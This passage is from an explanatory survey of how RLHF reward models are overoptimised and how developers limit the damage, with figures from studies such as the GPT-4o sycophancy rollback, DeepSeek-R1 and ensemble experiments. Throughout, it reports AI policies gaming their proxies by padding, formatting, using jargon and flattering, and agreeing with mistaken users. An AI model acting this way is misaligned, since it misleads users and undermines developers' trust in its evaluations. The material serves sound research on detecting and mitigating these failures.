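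Scoring fresh answers with the proxy generally works well and helps correct the policy's new mistakes, but the policy can also learn other behaviour that the proxy rewards. When the proxy is frozen, each round adds to the bias from the previous one.

Deleting all the comparisons with lists or bold text is a poor remedy. It removed 57% of the pairs in Zhang and colleagues' data and produced a less accurate proxy. They did better with a proxy that gives two scores, one for quality and one for formatting. The two scores are trained to predict the labels together, while a penalty keeps the quality score from correlating with the amount of formatting. The developer then discards the formatting score. This reduced the preference for bold text from 89% to 50.5% and for lists from 92.5% to 53%, with little or no loss of accuracy on RewardBench. But the method works only for features that the developer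 has thought of and can count.

An image generator can raise its score by making a picture more striking, even though it can't pad a picture of fixed size. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how models exploit their scorers, lists high-contrast artefacts in images alongside verbosity in text. It explains both in the same way: the scorer reduces many criteria to one number, which a model can raise more easily by producing surface features than by doing the task better. A developer could check an image scorer the way Zhang and colleagues checked text scorers, by changing only the contrast of an image and seeing whether the score goes up when the contrast does.

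### Jargon, vagueness and flattery

A preference for bold text isn't necessarily a mistake, because people may like it too. For *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) therefore collected judgments from people as well as models. They rewrote answers to make them longer, more structured, heavier in jargon, vaguer or more flattering, while trying to keep everything else the same. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs of answers, and the researchers compared four reward models' choices with the majority verdict.

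The reward models preferred the structured answer 89.5% of the time but disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of these pairs, because people also like structure, at least in small amounts. On jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with people more than half the time, so reversing their choices would have matched people more often. Of the features studied, these two are the closest to a confident tone, since jargon can make an answer seem expert without making it more useful.

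Over all five features, the proxies and other model judges disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. The features had an average correlation of +0.36 with a strong reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's. Some of this bias may come from small imbalances in the training data. When only one answer in a training pair contained jargon, that answer was preferred 54.4% of the time. As with length, a slight tendency in the labels can become a strong one in the proxy.

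The reward models preferred the flattering answer about half the time, as people did, but they disagreed with people on about 41% of the pairs. Two judges who each chose the flattering answer half the time for unrelated reasons would disagree on 50%, so the reward models were only slightly better than chance at predicting when people would prefer flattery. Chatbots acting as judges, including GPT-4o, did much worse, choosing the flattering answer 75% to 85% of the time. This is a reason to worry about proxies like Dong and colleagues', which learn mostly from a chatbot's labels.

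Bharadwaj and colleagues then retrained the reward models on extra pairs in which the answer with the unwanted feature always lost. The models' disagreement with people fell by about 23 percentage points for vagueness and 17 for jargon. But it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery, because the models had not been overrating these features. Like the length penalty, this kind of correction can overshoot if nobody checks it against people's judgments.

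### When a search makes a policy more agreeable

Flattery is one form of sycophancy. A more serious form is agreeing with a user who is wrong. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when optimisation makes this more common. Suppose the base policy agrees with a mistaken user in a share p of its answers and corrects the user in the rest. Under KL-penalised training, the share that agree changes by

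p(1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over the agreeing answers, m₀ is the same average over the corrections, and Z is the average over all answers. If the policy almost always gives the right answer, p is close to zero and training hardly changes p. Otherwise, the change depends on how the proxy scores the two groups.

With light optimisation, only their average scores matter. With heavy optimisation, the highest scores in each group matter most, so the direction can reverse. For example, suppose the base policy agrees with the user 30% of the time. The proxy gives every correction a score of 1. It gives most agreeing answers 0, but one in ten is so charming that it scores 3. Best-of-n then returns an agreeing answer this often:

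| n | Share of selected answers that agree with the mistaken user |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 2 | 13% |
| 4 | 12% |
| 8 | 22% |
| 16 | 39% |
| 64 | 86% |

A developer who tested this proxy with four samples would conclude that it cures sycophancy.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether real proxies score agreement above correction, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a reply. For each question, a model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and public reward models scored them. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. As n grew, best-of-n made the policy more sycophantic on these questions and less sycophantic on the others. An average over all the questions could therefore improve while the answers to about a third of them got worse.

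The bias can come from the labellers. A labeller who shares the user's misconception will tend to prefer the answer that confirms it. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. They haven't tested this, but many sources of human feedback work this way, including Chatbot Arena's votes and the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

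### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then one of the main models in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models by reinforcement learning on several weighted reward signals. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also believes that the user ratings probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. An earlier statement,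 *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

A small change in the weights of the two signals can make training favour flattery. Suppose the primary signal takes one point off a flattering answer and the user signal adds two. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight, a flattering answer loses 0.4 points overall. If its weight falls to 60%, the same answer gains 0.2 points, even though neither signal has changed.

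In OpenAI's account, the established signal held sycophancy in check and the new human feedback made it worse. This suggests a different problem from overoptimisation against a frozen proxy, which is how readers sometimes explain the episode. OpenAI probably used a model trained on users' ratings to score the policy's answers during training, since nobody had yet rated those answers, but it doesn't describe one or suggest that it predicted the ratings badly. A model that accurately predicted what users like in the moment could have had the same effect. Refreshing the proxy with more ratings of the same kind wouldn't have helped, because they would have taught it the same preference.

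Checking the result with people didn't help either. Before the release, OpenAI let a small number of users try the new version, and they seemed to like it. Its automated evaluations also looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' positive response. A human comparison protects against a proxy's errors only if people can see the problem when they choose, and a user who enjoys one agreeable reply may not notice that the model agrees with everything.

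### How developers refresh or restrict their proxies

Meta updated its proxies while training the chat models in *Llama 2* (2023). It collected more than a million human comparisons in 14 weekly batches. The average of about 70,000 a week was roughly 25 to 35 times the pace of the Skywork annotators.

As the models improved, the annotators found it harder to choose. They rated a much larger share of pairs as almost equal and a smaller share as having a clear winner. Each later label is therefore less informative. If the better answer leads by one point, about 14 labels are enough to identify it. If it leads by 0.2 points, people prefer it only 55% of the time, and reaching the same confidence takes about 380 labels. Refreshing the comparisons keeps them relevant to the current policy, but each round of improvement increases the number of labels needed in the next.

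An old proxy can do poorly on new data. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a production chat system whose developers add each new batch of comparisons to the reward model's training data. Before a batch was added, the existing reward models predicted its labels with about 55% to 60% accuracy for what the paper calls static chat and 50% to 55% for interactive chat. In the ideal case, 55% accuracy gives a search only 16% of the gain it would get from a perfect judge. Once the reward model had trained on a batch, its accuracy on that batch rose, and its accuracy on older batches held steady or improved slightly.

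These figures strongly support refreshing the proxies, but they may make the old ones look worse than they were if people often disagree about which reply is more engaging.

The Chinese company DeepSeek mostly avoided learned proxies. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. A program compared the model's final answer with the correct one or ran its code on test cases. The researchers did not use learned reward models for these tasks because they had seen policies exploit such models in large-scale training, and because retraining the reward models takes a lot of computation.

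The researchers did use a learned proxy for helpfulness. They trained it on 66,000 pairs of answers labelled by the company's own DeepSeek-V3 model rather than by people. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair four times with the answers in random order, and the researchers kept only pairs with a clear winner. They also kept the preferred and rejected answers about equal in length across the dataset, to make the proxy less likely to favour longer answers. Unlike Dong and colleagues' penalty, this doesn't require choosing how many points to deduct per character.

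In the last stage of training the final model, the researchers limited preference rewards from this proxy to the final 400 of 1,700 steps. When they used these rewards for more steps, they saw signs of reward hacking: the helpfulness score kept rising while the model's performance on programming contests fell. By contrast, an early version of the model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained on checkable rewards alone for 10,400 steps, and its accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

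The drop in programming contest performance is a useful warning sign, but it doesn't prove that the proxy was wrong about helpfulness. Programming contests measure a different skill, so the policy could have become more helpful in conversation while getting worse at programming. In that case, the remedy might be to include more programming in the training rather than to stop early. People would have to compare chat answers from before and after the extra training steps to show which explanation is right.

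### What a comparison group would add

Most of these records share this difficulty. For Llama 2, the policy, the proxy and the labels all changed from week to week. Meta also hired more annotators, who became more practised, and deliberately collected longer conversations. The final model may be much better than the first, but we can't tell from the record how much of the improvement came from refreshing the proxy. Measuring that would require a second policy trained for just as long on the same number of labels, all collected at the start. Zhang and colleagues' experiment with three rounds of labels shows that such a fair comparison is possible, at least with small models and a known bias.

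The GPT-4o update shows that a developer can miss the problem even with a comparison group. OpenAI tests many adjustments separately before it combines them, and each change in this update had looked beneficial on its own. The harm seems to have come from the combination. To find out which changes were responsible, a developer with three changes would have to train eight versions, one for every possible mix of the changes, including none of them. This may be too expensive for a large model, but the developer could try all eight on a small model first. The comparison would also need a direct measure of sycophancy, such as how often each version agrees with a user who is wrong, because users' approval had misled OpenAI.

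## Tests of ways to limit the harm from proxy errors

A developer who can't remove a proxy's errors can still try to limit the damage. Researchers have tested changing the scorer, changing the search, reweighting the old comparisons, and getting more out of a few new labels. Most of these methods need no new human judgements, so they avoid the cost of new labels but can't detect errors that the old comparisons don't reveal.

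### Scoring with several proxies

An ensemble is a group of proxies that each score every answer, so that if one makes a mistake, the others can correct it. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* describes a test of ensembles with a gold model. The researchers trained five proxies on the same comparisons, varying only the random seed, which sets the starting weights of the scoring layer and the order of the data. They combined the five scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a multiple of the variance.

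With 44-million-parameter proxies and a search through 12,500 answers, the ensembles' final gold score was up to about 30% higher than a single proxy's. When the researchers flipped a quarter of the training labels, the advantage grew to as much as 75%. Taking the lowest score in the ensemble, or penalizing variance among its members' scores, prevented any decline in quality. Averaging the scores did not prevent a decline when the labels were noisy, because one member's large overestimate still raises the average.

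In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but stopped it only when combined with a small KL penalty (β = 0.01). A single proxy needed a penalty 20 times as large, which reduced quality a good deal. Ensembles of four and five did about equally well, and ensembles of three did noticeably worse.

Running five proxies takes five times the computation of running one. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) proposes a single proxy with three scoring layers, which needs less computation. In reinforcement learning with a gold model, the gold score rose and then fell when an ordinary proxy was used. The researchers report that the three-layer version overcame this problem.

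Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reached a less favourable conclusion in *Helping or Herding?*, using comparisons labelled by people. They trained the language model T5 from scratch five times with different seeds, then made five proxies from each copy. All 25 proxies had nearly the same accuracy on held-out comparisons, but two proxies from different copies disagreed about the best of sixteen answers more than half the time.

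When three-billion-parameter proxies were used to search through summaries of Reddit posts, the summaries chosen by a single proxy beat the base policy's summaries 85.3% of the time. An ensemble of five proxies made from the same copy of T5 raised this to 87.3%, and an ensemble of five made from different copies raised it to 90%. The judge was a larger T5 model trained on the same comparisons, so it may share some of the proxies' errors. A second judge that was not trained on the comparisons also preferred the ensembles' choices, but its ratings showed more overoptimisation in reinforcement learning than the first judge's did.

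The same result weakens the test in which Bai and colleagues trained two proxies on separate halves of their data. Both proxies started from the same pretrained model, so Eisenstein and colleagues think the test may understate how far the policy exploited the first proxy.

Eisenstein and colleagues also examined what the policies wrote. In the helpfulness comparisons, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers used a particular list format. After reinforcement learning against an ensemble, about half of the policy's answers used it. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied more of the original post. A policy trained to write factually consistent summaries learned to keep them short and leave out numbers. The ensembles prevented none of this because all their members gave higher scores to outputs with these features. Members' scores tend to differ on borderline answers, but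 far from the training data they can all be wrong in the same direction.

### Why shared errors survive averaging

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain this limit through the covariance of the proxies' errors. If J proxies each have errors with variance σ², and the average correlation between two proxies' errors is ρ, then the error of their average score has variance

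σ² · (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

As J grows, this falls towards a limit of ρσ². A disagreement penalty measures the variance of the scores around their average, which has an expected value of σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J.

The table applies both formulas to the ideal case where quality and error are normal with a standard deviation of one.

| Correlation between errors | Share of a perfect judge's gain, one proxy | Five proxies | Unlimited proxies | Disagreement among the five |
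|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71% | 91% | 100% | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 71% | 79% | 82% | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 71% | 72% | 73% | 0.08 |

Disagreement among the ensemble's members is lowest in the bottom row, where the ensemble helps least. A developer who took agreement as a sign of safety would be most confident there. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) contains a related proof that if the members of an ensemble share a bias, adding more of them leads to the policy that scores best on the biased average.

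A developer also cannot find an error shared by every proxy in the ensemble by studying the scores. Each score is the answer's true quality plus the proxy's error, so adding any amount to the quality and subtracting it from every proxy's error leaves all the scores unchanged. Only evidence from outside the ensemble, such as a human judgement or a checked answer, can separate quality from shared error.

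Afrin and Shihab found that four real reward models were worth only about 1.5 independent ones. By their formula, that implies a correlation of about 0.56 between the models' errors, at which even an unlimited number of models would be worth only 1.8. The models may be more independent than this suggests, because the errors were measured against another model's scores, and noise in those scores looks exactly like an error that all the proxies share. Afrin and Shihab show that two outside measures of quality can solve this problem if their errors are unrelated.

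The paper's most direct test used 120 mathematics problems and five reward models. A very small language model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and 44 problems had at least one correct answer. The best single reward model picked a correct answer to 9 problems, and the plain average of all five did so for 12. Three other ways of combining the scores (taking the lowest, penalising disagreement and weighting by covariance) each got 13, which is too small a difference to favour any of them over the plain average. Averaging all five raised accuracy by 2.8 percentage points over a typical single model, with a 95% interval of 0.3 to 5.8, but it still missed 32 of the 44 problems that had a correct answer available.

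### A proxy built from separate factors

Another way to change the scorer is to limit what it can learn. An ordinary proxy computes its score from thousands of internal features, any of which may reflect length or style. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, replace these features with a set of factors that can't be negative. The score is

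r = θ₁Φ₁ + θ₂Φ₂ + … + θ_KΦ_K

where θ measures how strongly each factor is present in an answer and Φ is the factor's weight across all answers. The model is Bayesian because it learns a probability distribution for each of these quantities instead of a single value. A term in the training loss pulls the distributions towards ones in which most factors are close to zero. Each answer then activates only a few factors, and factors that don't consistently help to predict people's choices lose their weight.

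A two-billion-parameter proxy trained this way on 40,000 comparisons got 74.2% of held-out pairs right, compared with 68.8% for an ordinary proxy and 69.9% for an ensemble of ordinary ones. The gain was much smaller for a strong eight-billion-parameter proxy, whose RewardBench score rose from 93.1% to 93.6%. Duan and colleagues also used test pairs in which the worse answer was deliberately longer and better formatted, and the correlation between score and length fell from 0.49 to 0.12, although nothing in the training had identified length as a problem.

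The method should work best on features that predict the labels by accident. But if labellers consistently favour long answers, length helps predict their choices, so the training does not discourage the use of length.

There is little evidence from human judges. Two experts compared 50 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair from a policy trained with this proxy and the other from the same policy before training. On average they preferred the trained policy 51% of the time and the original 31%, with the rest tied. With so few pairs, this lead could be due to chance. The comparison also doesn't show that the new proxy is better than an ordinary one, because the experts saw no policy trained with an ordinary proxy. In automated tests, a second policy trained with the new proxy improved at following instructions, but its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell from 72.5%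 to 60.7%.

### Penalising unfamiliar answers

A developer can also make the search more careful without changing the proxy. Yu and colleagues' method, caution, lowers the scores of answers that it predicts badly. It reverses curiosity, a reinforcement learning technique that rewards an agent for reaching situations it predicts badly.

The method first needs a way to recognise unfamiliar answers. As the proxy reads an answer, each of its layers produces a list of numbers that represents the text. Yu and colleagues train a small second network to predict one layer's numbers, using only answers that the base policy typically writes. The network learns to predict typical answers well but has no practice on unusual ones, so a large prediction error suggests that an answer is unfamiliar. The search then picks the answer with the highest value of

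proxy score − λ · (prediction error)²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Training the network requires prompts but no labels. Computing the penalty costs about as much as scoring an answer.

The experiments used a three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 policy and up to 512 answers per problem. The second network was trained only on answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, so the other two tests were outside its training data too. Each cell of the table gives the best accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

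| Problems | Proxy alone | Penalty alone | Proxy with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 81.3%, then 80.3% | 82.6%, then 81.1% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 13.6%, then 11.9% | 12.3%, then 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3%, then 1.7% | 22.9%, then 22.1% | 18.5%, then 11.0% |

On GSM8K, the caution penalty removed most of the decline and beat the best result of the proxy alone. On the harder problems, the penalty worked better without the proxy than with it, because the proxy's scores made results worse and the penalty only partly offset this. A developer would need some known correct answers to discover the problem, since the proxy gives high scores whether it helps or harms.

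The second network has to predict the proxy's features well, but larger versions that predicted them more accurately gave worse search results, probably because they could also predict the features of unfamiliar answers. The choice of features also matters. When Yu and colleagues had the network predict the output of a randomly initialised network instead, accuracy at n = 512 never rose above 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for the best setting of their own method.

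In one example from Yu and colleagues, a long, wrong answer about the weight of some laundry ranked first of 1,000 by proxy score and 996th after the penalty. The answer also lacked the special marker that the instructions required before the final number, and they think this is probably why the network rated it as unfamiliar. Some of the penalty's benefit may therefore come from detecting answers in the wrong format, which a simple program could also do.

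Cautious methods can reject very good answers because they are unfamiliar. In the earlier example, the right correction multiplied familiar scores by 0.8 and unfamiliar ones by 0.2. Suppose an unfamiliar answer has a true quality of 2.5 and the proxy scores it correctly. The correction, though right on average, reduces this answer's score to 0.5, so it loses to a familiar answer that scores only 1. Huang and colleagues' pessimistic method had a similar drawback, as it gained less than best-of-n when the proxy was good. This may be unacceptable to a developer who is searching for exceptional answers.

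### Choosing how hard to select

The simplest way to control a search is to change n, the number of answers drawn. Khalaf and colleagues also examine soft best-of-n, in which a program draws n answers and picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(λ · score), where λ sets the strength of selection. If three answers score 0, 1 and 3, the program picks the top answer 84% of the time with λ = 1 and 63% of the time with λ = 0.5. Weaker selection limits the damage when the top score is moderately wrong, but it hardly helps when the error is enormous, because an answer that scores 30 would win almost every time at either setting.

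They also propose best-of-Poisson, which generates a random number of answers for each prompt. If scores are evenly spread between 0 and 1, as they are after converting them to ranks, the result is almost the same as the exact solution of KL-penalised training, differing by at most 0.007 nats for the same average score. A developer could use this to preview different strengths of the KL penalty without training a policy for each.

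Khalaf and colleagues' algorithm HedgeTune finds the setting at which true quality peaks for any of these methods. It uses a set of answers with both proxy scores and true scores. True scores are scarce, but human comparisons can replace them.

### Re-weighting the old comparisons

As a policy changes, some of the old comparisons remain relevant to what it now writes and others don't. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, retrain the proxy with more weight on the relevant ones. The weight of a comparison between answers a and b is

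w = π(a)π(b) / (π₀(a)π₀(b))

where π is the current policy's probability for an answer and π₀ is the base policy's. If the policy has become twice as likely to write each of the two answers, the comparison counts four times as much.

The training data is weighted because a proxy can't represent human preferences perfectly. Even with unlimited data, unweighted training finds the proxy that fits best on the base policy's answers, which is generally not the one that fits best on the current policy's. Ackermann and colleagues proved that with enough data the weighted proxy approaches the best fit for the current policy. But their bound on its error grows in proportion to the largest weight, so a few very large weights can make the bound useless.

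A rough calculation shows how quickly this happens. If the logarithm of π/π₀ is normally distributed over the base policy's answers, then at a KL divergence of d nats, M weighted comparisons are worth about M·exp(−4d) unweighted ones. The table starts with 100,000 comparisons. Ackermann and colleagues mention the standard remedy of flattening the weights by raising them to a power between 0 and 1.

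| KL divergence from the base policy | Effective comparisons with full weights | With weights raised to the power ¼ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 nats | 13,500 | 88,000 |
| 1 nat | 1,800 | 78,000 |
| 2 nats | 34 | 61,000 |
| 10 nats | about 1 | 8,200 |

Flattening the weights keeps more of the data but corrects less. Under the same assumption, weights raised to the power ¼ represent a policy only a sixteenth as far from the base. For a policy at 10 nats, the proxy would be trained on data weighted to represent a policy at 0.6 nats.

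Ackermann and colleagues retrain the proxy only at intervals, because retraining it after every change to the policy would take too much computation. They report better results than ordinary reinforcement learning and DPO on Reddit summaries and on a chatbot task. These results suggest that a partial correction can be useful, although reweighting existing comparisons cannot supply the missing comparisons for new answers.

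In *Solving the Inverse Alignment Problem for Efficient RLHF*, Krishna and Sahoo (2024) select comparisons instead of weighting them. They pause training, have the policy answer the prompts in an old dataset of about 75,000 comparisons, and use a separate model to measure how similar in style the old answers are to the new ones. They then train the proxy on the 2,000 comparisons that match best. They ran two rounds of this with GPT-2 medium (345 million parameters) as the policy, and had Gemini 1.5 Pro judge 1,000 pairs of answers for each result.

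| Which old answers had to resemble the policy's | Win rate against a proxy trained on 2,000 random comparisons, rounds 1 and 2 | Win rate against a proxy trained on all 75,000, rounds 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both answers in the pair | 54%, 55% | 38%, 41% |
| Either answer, half of each kind | 50%, 53% | 36%, 55% |
| The rejected answer | 53%, 57% | 37%, 55% |
| The preferred answer | 56%, 59% | 40%, 41% |

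Choosing relevant comparisons worked better than choosing at random in almost every case. The evidence that a few thousand chosen comparisons can match 75,000 is much weaker. Two filters gained 18 or 19 points in the second round while the other two barely changed, and the filter that did best against randomly chosen comparisons was among the worst against the full dataset. Differences between training runs could explain this pattern. The policy was also very small, and no people judged the answers.

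### Building a proxy from a few thousand labels

New labels can supply what old comparisons lack, and a proxy can extend a small number of them to many more answers. In *Cost-Effective Proxy Reward Model Construction with On-Policy and Active Learning*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) had a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 policy write four answers to each of 16,800 prompts. One of OpenAI's GPT models, acting as the expert, scored between 400 and 4,800 of these 67,200 answers, and a second copy of Llama 2 learned to imitate the scores. This proxy scored the remaining answers, and the researchers trained the policy with DPO on the best and worst answer to each prompt. Because the expert was a model, the results show how to save on expensive labels but not how well the method would work with human labels.

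Training the policy through a proxy, with 1,700 labels, raised its score on AlpacaEval 2 from about 3.2% to between 4.3% and 4.5%. Its accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, rose by 1.0 to 1.4 points when the prompt included examples. Training the policy on the same number of labels without a proxy improved it by less than 0.1 points. Training through a proxy also did better in Asghari and colleagues' much larger simulation.

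Chen and colleagues used active learning to choose which answers to label. Their method spreads the labels out so that no unlabelled answer or prompt is very different from a labelled one, as measured by a language model's internal features. It usually did slightly better than random choice on MMLU, but the two were about equal on AlpacaEval 2. Earlier attempts also had mixed results. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving in which choosing comparisons by ensemble disagreement worked no better than choosing at random. The evidence is stronger for labelling the policy's own answers than for any particular way of choosing among them.

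More labels did not always help. With randomly chosen answers, the gain on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 1.4 points with 1,200 labels to 0.9 points with 4,800, although the proxy had become more accurate. Chen and colleagues suspect overoptimisation, but the results varied by 0.5 to 0.8 points from run to run, so the drop may be due to chance.

### An audit with human raters

A developer can also use human labels to find out when to stop searching. Suppose the developer plans to use best-of-n with n up to 1,024. Drawing 1,024 answers to each of several hundred prompts is enough to find the winner, the answer the proxy scores highest, at every n up to that limit. For each n, people compare the winner with an ordinary answer to the same prompt, shown in random order, without knowing which is which. If the proxy works, they will prefer the winner, and the developer looks for the n at which this preference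 stops growing.

The number of comparisons depends on the smallest preference worth detecting. To tell a true win rate of 55% from 50%, the developer needs

(1.96 · 0.5 + 0.84 · √(0.55 · 0.45))² / 0.05² ≈ 783 comparisons

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With 400 comparisons, that chance would be about 50%.

The two illustrative proxies from earlier, with β = 0.12 and β = 0.20, show what such an audit might find. In the table, the gain in quality is used as a lead in the Bradley–Terry formula.

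| n | People prefer the winner, β = 0.12 | People prefer the winner, β = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60% | 59% |
| 16 | 64% | 61% |
| 64 | 67% | 61% |
| 256 | 68% | 59% |
| 1,024 | 68% | 57% |

With 783 comparisons in each cell, each figure is uncertain by about 3.4 points, and the difference between two cells in a column is uncertain by almost five points. The developer could therefore see that both proxies help, but would struggle to distinguish the results at n = 16 from those at n = 64. Comparing the winners at two values of n directly, as suggested earlier for best-of-16 and best-of-1,000, can detect smaller differences.

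When in doubt, the developer should stop at the smaller n. With the second proxy, stopping at 16 is close to the best choice, and going on to 1,024 would lose more than a third of the gain. With the first, stopping at 16 loses little, because people would prefer the best of 1,024 to the best of 16 only about 54% of the time. Quality could in principle fall and then recover at a much larger n, but in that case stopping early would only miss an improvement.

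Testing one proxy at all five values of n takes about 3,900 comparisons. That is up to two weeks of work at the Skywork annotators' pace, and it costs between $400 and $6,100 at the human-label prices given earlier.

A model judge could reduce the number of human labels needed, but not by much. The judge labels a large number of pairs, people label some of them, and the developer uses the pairs with both labels to correct the judge's average. If people and the judge each pick either answer about half the time and agree a share a of the time, the number of human labels needed falls at best to a fraction 1 − (2a − 1)² of the original. With 75% agreement, 783 labels become about 590. Halving the number takes about 85% agreement. When two labellers agree 73% of the time, even a perfect judge would agree with one of them only 80% of the time, which saves just over a third. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt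 (2025) state a similar limit in the subtitle of *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, which is that a model judge can at most double the value of the human labels. The proxy under audit can't serve as the judge, because it always gives its own winner the higher score.

People can share a proxy's bias, as the GPT-4o update showed, so the developer should also measure known problems directly, such as length and agreement with mistaken users. After the audit, the developer can add the comparisons to the proxy's training data, where they are especially useful because they cover its highest-scoring answers. The next audit needs new prompts, since the proxy will have been trained on people's verdicts on the old ones.
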